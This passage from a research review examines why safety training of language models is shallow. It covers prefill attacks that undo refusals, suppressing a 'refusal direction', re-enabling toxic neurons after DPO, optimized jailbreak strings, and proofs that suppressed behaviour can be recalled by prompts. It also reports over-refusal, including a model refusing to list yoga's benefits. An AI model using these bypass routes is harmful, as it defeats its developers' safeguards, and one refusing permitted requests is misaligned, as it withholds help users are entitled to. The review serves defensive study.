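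Zhang, Estornell and colleagues tested longer prefills, using up to thousands of tokens from harmful answers. After 500 prefilled tokens, Gemma-2-9B with Qi-style recovery training refused 47% to 61% of the time, depending on the set of requests, while the same model without it refused at most 1.3% of the time. Recovery training therefore had a large effect well past the 100 tokens it covered, though a much smaller one than near the start. Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model from 2025, refused less than a quarter of the time after 100 prefilled tokens. These rates are based on refusal phrases in the next 50 tokens, so a harmless change of subject would count as a failure.

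### Carrying refusal through the answer

Because refusal is tied to the start of an answer, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues tried creating a new start partway through. A chat model reads a marker that opens the assistant's turn just before it answers. Their program pauses the answer about every 100 tokens, copies the text so far and adds that marker to the copy. The model then continues the copy for up to 20 tokens. If these contain a refusal, the program stops the original answer. Otherwise, it deletes the copy and lets the answer continue. The method needs no training, and it restored Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate to over 95% even after 500 prefilled tokens.

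The result suggests that chat models can recognize harmful text at any depth, but that ordinary generation rarely prompts them to act on it. The marker returns the model to the one position where training taught it to decide whether to refuse, now with the harmful text in view. The method depends on the original refusal training and did worse on models where that training was weak, such as those from DeepSeek. A second version, which reads the model's internal state at the marker without generating extra text, refused close to 100% of the time on the open models tested, with openings of up to 2,500 tokens.

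*Align in Depth* calls its remedy progressive detoxification, one of the few direct links in terminology between the two problems. Zhang, Liu and colleagues rewrite each harmful request into a harmless one with similar wording, collect a harmless answer to it, and train the model so that its internal state partway through a harmful answer moves towards its state for the harmless answer. The target is relevant, inoffensive text, much as in detoxification, and the model keeps redirecting the answer as it generates it. They report low success rates for six existing attacks on two models, along with less over-refusal.

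Diffusion language models start from a sequence of blanks and fill in tokens over many steps, in no fixed order. *Beyond Token Positions* (2026) found that refusal words in these models concentrate both in the early steps and at the start of the answer. Fixing a refusal phrase in advance made the models safest when the phrase was at the start, and fixing an agreeing phrase there reduced safety the most. Tokens fixed in early steps also mattered when they were elsewhere in the answer. Left-to-right generation therefore does not fully explain why openings matter, and whatever text a model settles first seems to constrain the rest.

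### Deciding before answering

Other researchers accept that a short span decides the answer and try to improve that span. In *SHALLOWDEFEND*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) train a chat model to write an assessment of what the user wants, then a decision to comply or refuse, and then the reply. In one version, the training reward depends only on whether the decision is correct for the conversation. The method targets conversations that spread a harmful request over several messages. On five sets of such conversations, the average share of safe replies rose from 59.9% to 90.4% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 46.1% to 93.4% for Qwen3-8B.

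Ma and colleagues also measured per-token KL divergence between the trained model and a copy without the extra training, given the same instructions. The divergence was spread over the assessment, peaked near the decision and then faded. They interpret this as different from the shallow pattern, since the change is no longer concentrated in the first few tokens. The measurement is weaker than it sounds because they scored every model on the same text to keep the comparison fair. That text was an answer from the base model without the instructions, and it contained no assessment or decision. "The assessment phase" therefore means the positions where the trained model would normally have written an assessment. Both models were also chat models before the extra training, so the curve shows only what that training added, not the effect of their original refusal training.

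Ma and colleagues' experiments on the decision itself are better evidence. When they wrote the decision for the model, an untrained copy was perfectly safe after "refuse" and mostly unsafe after "comply". Qi and colleagues found the same dependence on a supplied opening in base models. The trained models stayed much safer than the untrained ones even after "comply", so training had changed the replies as well as the label. But when Ma and colleagues supplied a refusal and then the first tokens of a harmful reply, every model became less safe as the supplied text grew longer, gradually for Llama and quickly for Qwen. They accept this limit because their defence assumes an attacker who writes only the user's messages. The training also raised over-refusal on XSTest from 10.0% to 20.4% for Llama and from 7.2% to 26.4% for Qwen.

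Reasoning models seem to have the same problem, even though they write hundreds or thousands of tokens before the answer and could change course along the way. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) tested four open models with 7 to 20 billion parameters. A simple classifier that read the model's internal state at the first token of reasoning predicted fairly well whether the final answer would be a refusal. Given one request that ended in refusal and one that ended in an answer, it ranked the pair correctly 84% to 95% of the time. The word at that position predicted the outcome far less well.

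An early prediction would be harmless if the model could still revise it, so Ri and colleagues cut the reasoning off at various points and sampled eight answers from each cut. They scored disagreement among the eight as 4q(1 − q), where q is the share of refusals, which gives 1 for an even split and 0 when all eight agree. After the first fifth of the reasoning, the score already averaged below 0.2, about what a 95-to-5 split would give. Turning the reasoning off left the usual outcome unchanged for 70% to 97% of requests. Where reasoning did change the outcome, it made each model either more willing to answer or more willing to refuse in general, and none of the four models improved on both harmful and harmless requests.

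This looks like the shallow pattern moved forward into the reasoning. *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found a matching weakness when another model writes the start of that reasoning. The paper took the first 200 words of reasoning from the least safe of five related models and had the other four continue from them. Their average share of safe answers fell from 58% to 37%. When the safest model supplied the reasoning instead, the average for the other four rose from 44% to 64%, and the least safe model gained the most, going from 14% to 51%.

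Their remedy applies the idea of recovery examples to reinforcement learning. They start the model's reasoning with unsafe thoughts on harmful requests and overly cautious thoughts on harmless ones, then reward only the final answer, so the model must override the planted start to earn the reward. Compared with the same reinforcement learning without planted reasoning, safety scores rose by 12.3% on plainly harmful requests and 21.0% on jailbreaks, helpfulness on harmless but suspicious-looking requests rose by 7.8%, and mathematical ability held up. The jailbreak tests used no planted reasoning. *AdvChain* (2025) uses supervised training on examples in which the reasoning goes wrong and then corrects itself, because a model trained only on perfect reasoning lets a small early error grow.

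Ri and colleagues are less optimistic about such methods. The defences they tested mostly made models refuse more requests of every kind, and added little reasoning that affected the outcome. They do not appear to have tested Peng and colleagues' method, which explicitly trains against over-refusal, and Peng and colleagues used models that initially had weak safety training. The two teams may therefore disagree because they chose different methods and models.

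Per-token divergence from the base model cannot show whether a refusal is already determined at the first token or depends on the reasoning that follows. *SAVeR²* (2026) reports that its reasoning-based training keeps this divergence high throughout answers to safety-related requests and low on general ones, and takes this as a sign of deep alignment. But a model trained to write long passages about safety would produce the same curve even if its refusal were determined at the first token. Cutting off the reasoning and sampling again, as Ri and colleagues did, can distinguish the two cases.

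## What changes inside the model

Two models can assign nearly the same probabilities to text even if one has lost the ability to write abuse and the other has kept it but rarely uses it. To tell them apart, researchers have to examine their weights and their internal states, which are the lists of numbers a model computes for each token. Lee and colleagues examined both in the GPT-2 model they had detoxified with DPO.

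### How GPT-2 promotes toxic words

Lee and colleagues used a 24-layer GPT-2, in which each token's internal state consists of 1,024 numbers. To find toxicity in these states, they trained a linear probe, a classifier that decides from a single weighted sum of the numbers. They took 561,808 online comments labeled for toxicity, held some back for testing, and trained the probe on the last layer's states, averaged over each comment. The probe correctly classified 94% of the held-back comments. Its 1,024 weights define a direction in the space of internal states, and states further along that direction look more like those of toxic comments.

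A probe can pick up information that the model never uses, so the researchers tested whether the direction affects GPT-2's output. They used the 1,199 prompts that Gehman and colleagues had marked as hard in RealToxicityPrompts. Subtracting the direction from the last layer's state lowered the average toxicity score of the continuations from 0.453 to 0.245.

They then looked for the weights responsible. Each layer has 4,096 neurons, and each neuron has a trigger and an output, both lists of 1,024 numbers. The better the current state matches the trigger, the more of its output the neuron adds to the state:

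new state = old state + Σᵢ mᵢvᵢ, with mᵢ = σ(kᵢ · old state)

Here kᵢ is a neuron's trigger, vᵢ is its output and mᵢ is its activation. The function σ keeps strong matches almost unchanged and reduces poor ones to roughly zero. Before rescaling, each neuron multiplies the probability of a word w by exp(mᵢ × (e_w · vᵢ)), where e_w is the list of numbers that represents the word. For example, if e_w · vᵢ is 0.5 for an insult, an activation of 4 makes the insult about 7.4 times as likely, while an activation of 0.2 makes it about 1.1 times as likely.

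Lee and colleagues picked out the 128 neurons whose outputs point most nearly in the probe's direction. Several promote recognizable groups of words, such as swear words or insults like "stupid" and "idiots". Subtracting the output of one such neuron lowered the toxicity score to 0.305. A neuron's activation depends on the preceding text, so a hostile opening may draw out abuse by moving the model's internal state towards patterns that activate such neurons.

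### What DPO changed in GPT-2

To train GPT-2 with DPO, Lee and colleagues made 24,576 pairs of continuations from Wikipedia sentences. For each sentence, GPT-2 generated an ordinary continuation and, when steered by PPLM, a toxic one. Training then raised the probability of the ordinary continuation relative to the toxic one, and the model stopped improving after about 6,000 pairs. On the 1,199 hard prompts, the average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose slightly, from 21.7 to 23.3.

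The weights had barely changed, and every set had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original version (1 means an identical direction). The toxic neurons still had the same triggers and outputs, but they were less active. Many tiny changes in earlier layers had added up to an offset that consistently shifted the internal state away from the toxic neurons' triggers. Most of the neurons behind this shift were nearly inactive on these prompts. GPT-2's activation function σ gives such neurons a small negative activation, so a tiny change to each one's output still adds a little to the state, with its sign reversed.

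To check this explanation, Lee and colleagues strengthened the triggers of seven toxic neurons in the detoxified model. Its toxicity score rose to 0.458, about the level before DPO, without further training. They conclude that DPO had bypassed the model's ability to write toxic text rather than removed it.

This is good evidence for claim 1, because so small a change could not have taught the model to write abuse. The match between 0.458 and the original 0.453 is less informative than it looks, because the score must depend on how much the researchers strengthened the triggers. Perplexity stayed at 23.3, so the rest of the training also remained in place.

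Lee and colleagues conjecture that the KL penalty in preference training causes the small, scattered changes, because it discourages the model from moving far from what it learned in pretraining. They contrast their result with earlier work on fine-tuning without such a penalty, in which models learned a "wrapper" in their last layers. But that work used artificial tasks, and Lee and colleagues did not vary the penalty. The penalty also applies to a model's predictions, not its weights, so it does not guarantee small weight changes. It might explain why the changes are spread so thinly, but it is a weaker explanation of why the original ability survived, since a wrapper would also leave that ability in place.

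### A correction from four models

In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024, revised 2025), Yang, Sondej and colleagues tested how much of the improvement came from lower activations in toxic neurons. Andrew Lee co-wrote both papers. The team used DPO to train GPT-2 and the base models Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B on the same kind of pairs. Then, in each pre-DPO model, they set the activations of selected neurons to their post-DPO averages. If toxic neurons explain the effect, changing only their activations should reproduce most of it.

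The table gives average toxicity scores on the 1,199 hard prompts. The scores come from Detoxify, an open classifier, so the GPT-2 figures differ from those Lee and colleagues obtained with Perspective API.

| | Before DPO | After DPO | Only the 256 most toxic neurons changed | Four groups of neurons changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 0.139 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 0.278 |
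| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 0.260 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 0.138 |

Changing the toxic neurons produced 24% of DPO's toxicity reduction in GPT-2, 16.5% in Mistral, and about 3% in Llama and Gemma. The rest came from small shifts across the whole network. DPO made slightly more than half of all neurons push the model's internal state less towards toxicity and made the others push it more, for a net reduction.

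Yang and colleagues sort the helpful neurons into four groups. DPO lowered activations in the two groups whose outputs point towards toxicity and raised them in the two whose outputs point away from it. Within each pair, one group was active before DPO and the other had slightly negative activations. Changing all four groups matched or exceeded DPO's effect in GPT-2 and Mistral and came close in Llama and Gemma.

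Together, the four groups contain every neuron whose contribution to toxicity fell, or 57,501 of 98,304 in GPT-2. Since these are more than half of the neurons and were chosen because they changed in the helpful direction, it is not surprising that they reproduce the improvement. The result is better evidence that the effect is widely spread than that the groups have separate functions.

Lee and colleagues' claim that DPO works mainly by keeping toxic neurons inactive is wrong. Their broader finding still holds, because DPO barely changed the neurons' outputs in any of the four models (the cosine similarity was 0.99). Yang and colleagues also think the KL penalty is the likely reason. They describe the harmful ability as "thinly masked" and expect that small disruptions anywhere in the network could expose it. The two experiments are compatible because they measure different things, and strengthening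 seven neurons can outweigh suppression elsewhere.

### Erasing the ability instead

If DPO only masks toxicity, a method that removes it should be harder to undo. *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2026) introduces such a method, REPO, which uses the same pairs. REPO trains a small classifier to tell from the model's internal state at each token whether the text is the toxic or the harmless continuation. At the same time, it trains the language model to make that classifier fail, so the model's states for toxic text come to resemble those for harmless text. A KL penalty on the harmless continuations keeps ordinary writing close to the original model's.

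On the toxic half of the pairs, a small GPT-2 had a toxicity score of 0.096 after REPO, compared with 0.151 after DPO. Sepahvand and colleagues then tried to restore the toxicity. They fine-tuned the models on as few as ten toxic examples, cancelled the average change detoxification had made to the internal state, and searched for prompts that would bring back the old behaviour. They report that REPO withstood these attacks where DPO and other methods failed.

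The prompt search matters most for claim 2 because, unlike the 2019 search for triggers, it targeted detoxified models and bypassed the detoxification in several of them. The test was demanding because the search used the original model's internal states as a guide, which an ordinary user could not do.

Sepahvand and colleagues also found that REPO made large changes to the neurons that encode toxicity, despite its KL penalty. This counts against the idea that any such penalty prevents training from changing those neurons. However, REPO applies its penalty only to harmless text, while DPO uses its reference model on both continuations. The comparison therefore does not rule out Lee and colleagues' conjecture.

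REPO has not been shown to remove the ability completely. The classifier that judged the erasure has only two layers and takes input only from the last block of the network, so a stronger classifier might still find a difference. Toxicity is also hard to remove with methods designed to erase factual knowledge. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) reports poor results from adapting one such method, and attributes them to toxicity being distributed across layers. Welbl and colleagues instead filtered the training data to try to keep the ability from forming.

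### The refusal feature

Researchers have looked for a similar direction behind refusals. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, comparing each model's internal states on harmful and harmless requests. In each model, a single direction had a large effect on refusal. Suppressing it made the models comply with many harmful requests, and strengthening it made them refuse harmless ones. One model declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

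With the direction suppressed, the models answered harmful requests they had previously refused, and their scores on general knowledge and mathematics hardly changed. As with GPT-2, the ability to produce harmful text had survived training that made such text rare, which is strong evidence for claim 1. The effect was much weaker in the Llama 2 models when they had their usual system prompt, which contains explicit safety guidelines.

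A prompt can produce a similar change. In the smallest of the 13 models, Arditi and colleagues found that an optimized string reduced the refusal signal on harmful requests to about its level on harmless ones, while a random string of the same length did not. The model's attention shifted from the request to the string. They tested only one string on one model, but the result fits Ball and colleagues' finding that a string's success depends on how far it moves the internal state away from the refusal pattern.

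Toxicity in GPT-2 comes from pretraining and is part of the unwanted text, so subtracting its direction makes the model safer. Suppressing the refusal direction makes a chat model less safe, because refusal is part of the safe response. In a detoxified GPT-2, the offset is the closer counterpart to refusal, since it also prevents the unwanted behaviour and losing it brings that behaviour back.

Refusal may depend on more than one direction. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) used optimization to search for further directions in the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. They found several, some of which were independent, meaning that changing one did not alter the effect of another. They also found "concept cones", sets of directions in which every mixture of the basic directions also controls refusal.

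In contrast, *Minionese* (2026), which fitted such cones to three models in several languages, concluded that refusal across languages is "effectively one-dimensional". The main direction found in English also separated harmful from harmless requests in other languages. But the paper fitted the cones to recorded internal states without intervening in the models, so it measured how well directions separate requests, not how many can control refusal. Arditi and colleagues called their work an existence proof, so finding more directions does not contradict it. Refusal appears to depend on a small number of dimensions, probably more than one.

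### Judging a request and refusing it

Arditi and colleagues acknowledged that their direction might represent harm or danger instead of refusal. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, separated the two in Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 2 chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They examined the models' internal state at the last token of the request and at the last marker the chat program adds before the answer.

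Zhao and colleagues studied the models' mistakes because harmfulness and refusal otherwise coincide. When a model accepted a harmful request, its internal representation at the request's last token mostly resembled those of other harmful requests, but at the last marker it resembled those of accepted harmless ones. Wrongly refused harmless requests showed the reverse pattern. The request's last token therefore seems to mainly encode whether the request is harmful, and the last marker whether the model will refuse. Leaving out the markers reduced refusals of harmful requests from 96% to 59% in Llama 3 and by smaller amounts in the other two models. This is consistent with Any-Depth Alignment, which restored refusals by inserting a new marker partway through an answer.

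These are correlations, so Zhao and colleagues also ran a causal test. To each request, they added a question about whether the request could cause harm, with "Certainly" as the answer for yes and "No" for no. For a harmless request, the right answer is "No", which is also the kind of word that begins a refusal. When they pushed the internal state along the harmfulness direction, the models began to answer "Certainly". When they pushed it along the refusal direction, the models generally kept answering "No". This difference suggests that the two directions represent different things.

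The separation between the harmfulness and refusal signals changes the explanation of some jailbreaks. Optimized strings and role-play templates generally lowered the refusal signal, but in some cases the harmfulness signal stayed high. In those cases, the model still internally judged the request harmful, and the failure came between that judgement and the response. Persuasive rewording sometimes changed the internal judgement itself to harmless.

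The same measurements support the idea that misleading surface cues cause over-refusal. When Llama 2 refused harmless requests from XSTest, its internal state at the end of each request usually still indicated that the request was harmless. Fine-tuning the models on up to 400 examples of harmful compliance made them accept new harmful requests, but their internal representation of how harmful those requests were hardly changed.

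### Is there a decision that GPT-2 lacked?

Base models can already recognize harm, so for claim 4 to hold inside the model, refusal training must have added something that turns this recognition into a refusal. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) tested five base models of the Mamba type, which process text without the attention mechanism of GPT-2. Given a harmful and a harmless prompt, a probe ranked them correctly 89% to 99% of the time. The smallest model had 130 million parameters, about as many as the smallest GPT-2. Mamba models differ from GPT-2 in design and training data, but the result makes it plausible that GPT-2 could also tell harmful requests from harmless ones. The 94% accuracy of Lee and colleagues' probe already shows that GPT-2 represents toxicity.

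A model's response also depends on more than whether it recognizes a kind of content. *How Alignment Routes* (Frank, 2026) reports on four models that answered politically sensitive questions in Chinese very differently. Qwen2.5-7B wrote propaganda in 94% of cases, whereas GLM-4-9B answered accurately in 88%. Yet probes detected political sensitivity in all four models with 94% to 99% accuracy.

Frank looked for it in Qwen3-8B, Phi-4-mini and Gemma-2-2B, using both political censorship and harmful requests. In each model, Frank identified one attention head (a component that brings information from earlier tokens into the current state) in a middle layer. Frank calls this head a gate because disabling it weakened 10 of the 14 tested later heads that strengthen the signal towards refusal. In Qwen, the gate comes just after the layers where the detection signal forms.

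The gate is a small part of the mechanism. Replacing its activity on a sensitive prompt with its activity on a matched harmless prompt closed only 1.1% to 8.5% of the measured difference between the two prompts. In a test of actual answers, Phi refused all 30 prompts with or without its gate. Changing 26 heads in several layers still left 18 refusals out of 30. If these models make a decision, it is spread over many components.

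*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) studied a multilingual model whose activations for harmful and harmless requests differ most in the middle layers. The change in activations that accompanies refusal becomes large only in the late layers, and it is nearly at right angles to the harm signal. This could explain how a model can detect harm in several languages and still refuse more reliably in some than in others.

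*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) found that refusal depends on a narrow signal of harm rather than the model's wider moral understanding, though it tested causation in only one model. This might explain why reasoning models sometimes fail to refuse requests whose harmful aim they had to infer.

Part of the refusal mechanism resembles detoxification. *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (2026) reports that the neurons act like an offset, pushing the internal state towards refusal by similar amounts on harmful and harmless prompts, while several attention heads do so mainly on harmful ones. These results measure how closely each component's output matches the refusal direction, so they do not establish how much each component affects the answer.

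None of these studies looked for a decision step in a detoxified model, and their models differ in both size and task. Lee and colleagues' GPT-2 has 355 million parameters and continues text, whereas the refusal studies used chat models that have about 2 to 72 billion parameters and answer requests. Size alone probably does not explain the difference, since Yang and colleagues found the same small, widespread changes in base models with 2 to 8 billion parameters.

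The training task is a better explanation. In Lee and colleagues' pairs, the non-toxic continuation is always preferred, whatever the prompt, so a model can satisfy that preference by shifting its internal state the same way every time. Refusal training rewards answering some requests and refusing others, so a constant shift would fail, and the model's response has to depend on the request. This supports claim 4, but the evidence would be stronger if researchers trained two copies of one base model, one on toxic continuations and the other on harmful requests, and ran Zhao and colleagues' test on both.

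## Formal arguments that suppressed behaviour stays reachable

The experiments on weights and internal states concern particular models, so they cannot show that the next training method will fail in the same way. A proof could show this if its assumptions held for every model. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) offer a proof in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, where they argue that for any behaviour that training has made rare but not impossible, some prompt can bring it back.

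### A model as a mixture of two

Wolf and colleagues describe a language model as a weighted mixture of two simpler models:

P(s) = α × P₋(s) + (1 − α) × P₊(s)

Here s is a stretch of text and P(s) is the probability the model assigns to it. P₋ is a badly behaved component, P₊ is a well-behaved one, and α is the weight of the bad component before any prompt. (α and β have different meanings here than in earlier formulas.) To define bad behaviour, Wolf and colleagues assume a score from −1 to +1 that rates every sentence on one quality, such as politeness. After any prompt, the average score of sentences from P₋ must be no higher than γ, a negative number.

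A prompt shifts the weights when it is more typical of one component than of the other. By Bayes' rule,

log odds of P₋ after the prompt = log(α ÷ (1 − α)) + log(P₋(prompt) ÷ P₊(prompt))

The last term is the evidence that the prompt provides for the bad component. With natural logarithms, it is measured in nats, and one nat multiplies the odds by about 2.7. β is the minimum average evidence per sentence that P₋ generates.

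Suppose α is 0.01 and each sentence of a prompt adds 1 nat. The log odds start at −4.6, and five sentences raise them to 0.4, which gives the bad component a weight of 0.60. If better training lowers α to 0.0001, the log odds start at −9.2, and ten sentences bring the weight to 0.69. The bad component's initial weight is a hundred times smaller, but an attacker needs a prompt only twice as long. Lowering α by another factor of a hundred, to one in a million, would raise the length to 14 sentences.

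The theorem sets a stricter standard than a weight of one half. For any small number ε, it guarantees a prompt of

(1/β) × (log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4)

sentences after which the model's average score is below γ + ε, almost as bad as that of P₋ alone. With β = 1 and ε = 0.1, this comes to about 8 sentences for α = 0.01 and 13 for α = 0.0001. The only way to escape the theorem by training is to make α exactly zero.

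### Detoxification and refusal in one formula

The formula does not depend on which behaviour P₋ represents. For GPT-2, P₋ could stand for abusive web text. Detoxification lowers α, and a hostile opening is evidence for P₋ because such openings are more common in abusive text. For a chat model, P₋ could stand for conversations in which an assistant complies with harmful requests. In both cases, training lowers the log odds of P₋, and context can raise them again.

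The arithmetic also reproduces patterns from the benchmarks. Suppose training divides the odds of abuse by ten in every context. A 5% chance of abuse becomes 0.5%, a fall of 90%, while a 95% chance becomes 66%, a fall of only 31%. GPT-2's toxicity figures show a similar slope, though part of it came from how toxicity was measured. Average scores can also mislead. With α at 0.0001, the chance that 25 unprompted samples include any from the bad component is about 0.25%, yet a ten-sentence prompt is enough to bring that component back.

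The same argument applies to the ideal result of preference training, which lowers the log odds of a harmful answer over a refusal by the difference in their rewards divided by the strength of the KL penalty. If the reward difference is about the same for every prompt, a prompt that raises the original model's log odds above the size of this reduction makes the harmful answer more likely than the refusal.

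This is the strongest formal case for continuity, since one short derivation yields claims 2 and 3 for both kinds of model. It does not yield claim 1, because Wolf and colleagues assume without proof that α is positive, meaning that the bad behaviour survived training.

The theorem also extends to some defences. If a program samples n answers and keeps the best-behaved one, the required prompt grows by only log(n)/β sentences. Welbl and colleagues' output filter worked similarly, with up to four attempts, which would add 1.4 sentences at β = 1. A fixed instruction to behave well, placed before the user's text, increases the required prompt length in proportion to the instruction's length.

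### Estimates from Llama 2

Nobody can extract the two components from a real model, so Wolf and colleagues made a substitute for P₋ by fine-tuning a copy of the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model to show an unwanted trait, such as disagreeableness. They fed text generated by this copy to the original chat model, whose predictions came close to the copy's after about three sentences. The original model also began to give disagreeable answers, though it still sometimes avoided them.

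Across the experiments, log(1/α) lay between 18 and 30, so the bad component started with a weight between one in 66 million and one in 10 trillion. β lay between 5 and 20 nats per sentence. These figures support the claim that a short prompt can outweigh very strong suppression. But the traits tested were disagreeableness and opposition to immigration, which developers probably train against much less heavily than helping with crimes.

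In the base version of Llama 2, β was about a fifth as large. Wolf and colleagues conjecture that preference training makes bad behaviour rarer but also more distinct from good behaviour, so that each sentence of a hostile prompt provides more evidence. In the worked example, lowering α from 0.01 to 0.0001 while raising β from 1 to 5 would shorten the required prompt from five sentences to two. If this is right, preference training could make a model safer on average but easier to manipulate. The evidence is thin because it covers only two traits and relies on a substitute for P₋.

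### Whether real models are mixtures

One can always write a model's distribution as a mixture, for example by dividing its training sources into two groups. The restrictive assumptions are about the components. P₋ has to stay bad after every possible prompt, although real sources of abuse also contain polite passages, and it has to remain distinguishable from P₊ however long the text becomes.

The worked example also assumes that training changes the mixture's weights and leaves its components alone. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*. They trained small GPT-2-style models on artificial text from five known sources, then trained them further to favour one source. Small amounts of supervised training mostly changed the starting weights, as the mixture predicts. DPO also changed the models' predictions within each source, including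 the favoured one, and the Bayesian formula fitted less well as training went on.

Arora and colleagues found that instruction tuning lowered the initial probability of unsafe behaviour in Llama 3.1 8B, but the behaviour returned as the prompt included more examples of it. Formulas that involve no Bayesian reasoning fitted their data equally well, so they do not claim to have proved that language models reason in a Bayesian way.

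Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, found that evidence accumulates more slowly than in the worked example. They asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct yes-or-no questions about traits such as narcissism after showing it up to 128 answers typical of someone with the trait. Their formula for the log odds after N examples is, in different symbols,

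log odds = b + c × N^(1 − d)

Here b is the starting log odds, c sets the strength of the evidence, and d sets how quickly the evidence from each further example weakens. The formula's predictions correlated at 0.98 with the model's held-out answers. If d is 0.5 and c is 1, a behaviour with a starting probability of 0.01 requires 22 examples, and one with a starting probability of 0.0001 requires 85. Making the behaviour a hundred times less likely therefore roughly quadruples the number of examples needed, rather than doubling it as in the simple example. Training gives more protection than that example suggests, but the protection is still finite.

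Bigelow and colleagues also found that shifting the model's internal state along a fixed direction adds a roughly constant amount to the log odds, unless the shift is very large. DPO detoxified GPT-2 largely through such a shift, so the detoxified model should behave much like a mixture with a smaller α. The mixture describes a chat model less naturally, because a constant shift cannot produce selective refusal.

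### When hostile text makes refusal likelier

The worked example treats each sentence as evidence for the bad component. For a base model, hostile text usually is evidence for it. But refusal training data contains many hostile requests followed by refusals, so an openly hostile message may be more typical of conversations where the assistant refuses. It would then be evidence against the bad component. If five hostile sentences each subtract 1 nat from the log-odds of the bad component, its weight falls from 0.01 to about 0.00007 instead of rising to 0.60.

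Two earlier results fit this reversal. Claude v1.3 refused a harmless request inside a role-play attack, and the most toxic web openings were weakly linked to the output of tuned models. Neither result measures the update directly. To do that, researchers could add hostile sentences one at a time, track the log odds of compliance after each one, and compare them with the log odds after harmless sentences of the same length.

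Wolf and colleagues rule out part of this possibility by assumption. Their theorems about instructions and conversations require every badly behaved sentence to be likelier under P₋ than under P₊, whoever writes it. They do allow the model's own replies to counteract the user's messages. If the model refuses a request for a racist statement, its refusal becomes part of the conversation and is evidence for P₊. Their estimates imply that a user needs roughly 1.5 to 3 sentences to offset each sentence of the model's replies.

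The reversal is consistent with the main theorem, which requires only that some text favours P₋. For a chat model, that text need not be hostile. The opening of a compliant answer is strong evidence of compliance, which may be why five prefilled tokens were enough to undo refusal in Llama-2-7B-Chat. With GPT-2, hostile text and effective text were mostly the same, apart from nonsensical triggers. This is claim 4 in formal terms, because refusal training can change which contexts bring the behaviour back.

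### Limits on prompts, and filters

Wolf and colleagues suggest that a limit on prompt length could in theory protect a model. Their estimates of log(1/α)/β put the limit at one to six sentences, which is impractical because ordinary messages are often longer. A limit would help more if evidence accumulates slowly, as Bigelow and colleagues found. *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks* (2025) argues from theory and experiments that training against short attacks also protects against longer ones.

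The theorem also gives little indication of how an attacker would find the prompt. Its proof samples text from P₋, which no user can access, although the Llama 2 experiment used a fine-tuned copy of an open model as a substitute. The theorem concerns a single prompt, so it doesn't account for a company noticing repeated attempts and closing the account. A more general question is whether a network is surjective, meaning that every output has some input that produces it. *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* (2025) proves results about the building blocks of modern networks, but notes that an architecture will rarely be surjective for every setting of its weights. Surjectivity also doesn't guarantee that the input is short or easy to find.

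Wolf and colleagues' main theorem does not cover filters outside the model. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove that for some models, no filter that runs much faster than the model can separate harmful prompts from innocent ones. The proof hides a harmful instruction in a time-lock puzzle, a coded message that takes a fixed amount of computation to open. The model has time to open it, but the filter does not. The result rests on a cryptographic assumption, and the researchers accept that the model they construct may behave in a contrived way. The proof rules out a much faster filter that works for every conceivable model, but it does not show that filters fail for existing models.

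Ball and colleagues prove a similar result for output filters, but note that such filters are trivial to build when harm is easy to judge. Harm is usually easy to judge in insults but often hard to judge in technical answers, so the result matters more for jailbreaks than for detoxification.

### Counting the possible answers

Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024), in *Mission Impossible*, argue that jailbreaks are unavoidable, and their argument does not assume a badly behaved component. They divide a prompt into a concept, such as "tutorial on making a cake", and a query, such as "Tell me how to". They assume that the concept alone determines which answers are possible, and that the query affects only their probabilities. An attacker can reword the query but must keep the concept. A jailbreak therefore makes harmful answers that were already possible more likely.

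Su and colleagues begin with pretraining. A model that predicts its training text well on average must also predict the harmful part fairly well, because its error on that part is at most the overall error divided by the harmful share, apart from a correction for limited data. If the overall error is 0.01 and 5% of prompts are harmful, the error on harmful prompts is at most 0.2. When the harmful share is tiny, the limit guarantees nothing. Meta's classifier flagged about 0.2% of the documents in Llama 2's training data, which would put the limit at 5, but the error can never exceed 1. Su and colleagues consider 0.2% far too low, because the classifier scored documents line by line and could miss harmful instructions whose individual lines look innocent.

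For a model after safety training, they suppose that a harmful concept has n possible answers. A jailbreak succeeds if harmful answers together reach some small share p of the probability, since an attacker who can ask repeatedly needs only about 1/p tries. They also suppose that rewording can move the model's distribution over answers by a distance of up to ε, unrelated to the earlier ε. The probability that an attacker succeeds is then at least

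1 − g × (1 − Φ(a + ε√(n − 1)))

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and the value a rises with the number of harmful answers among the n. The number g (γ with a subscript in the paper) measures how tightly training concentrates models in the part of the safe region from which the attacker cannot push them into the harmful region. It is 1 when training spreads models evenly over all possible distributions.

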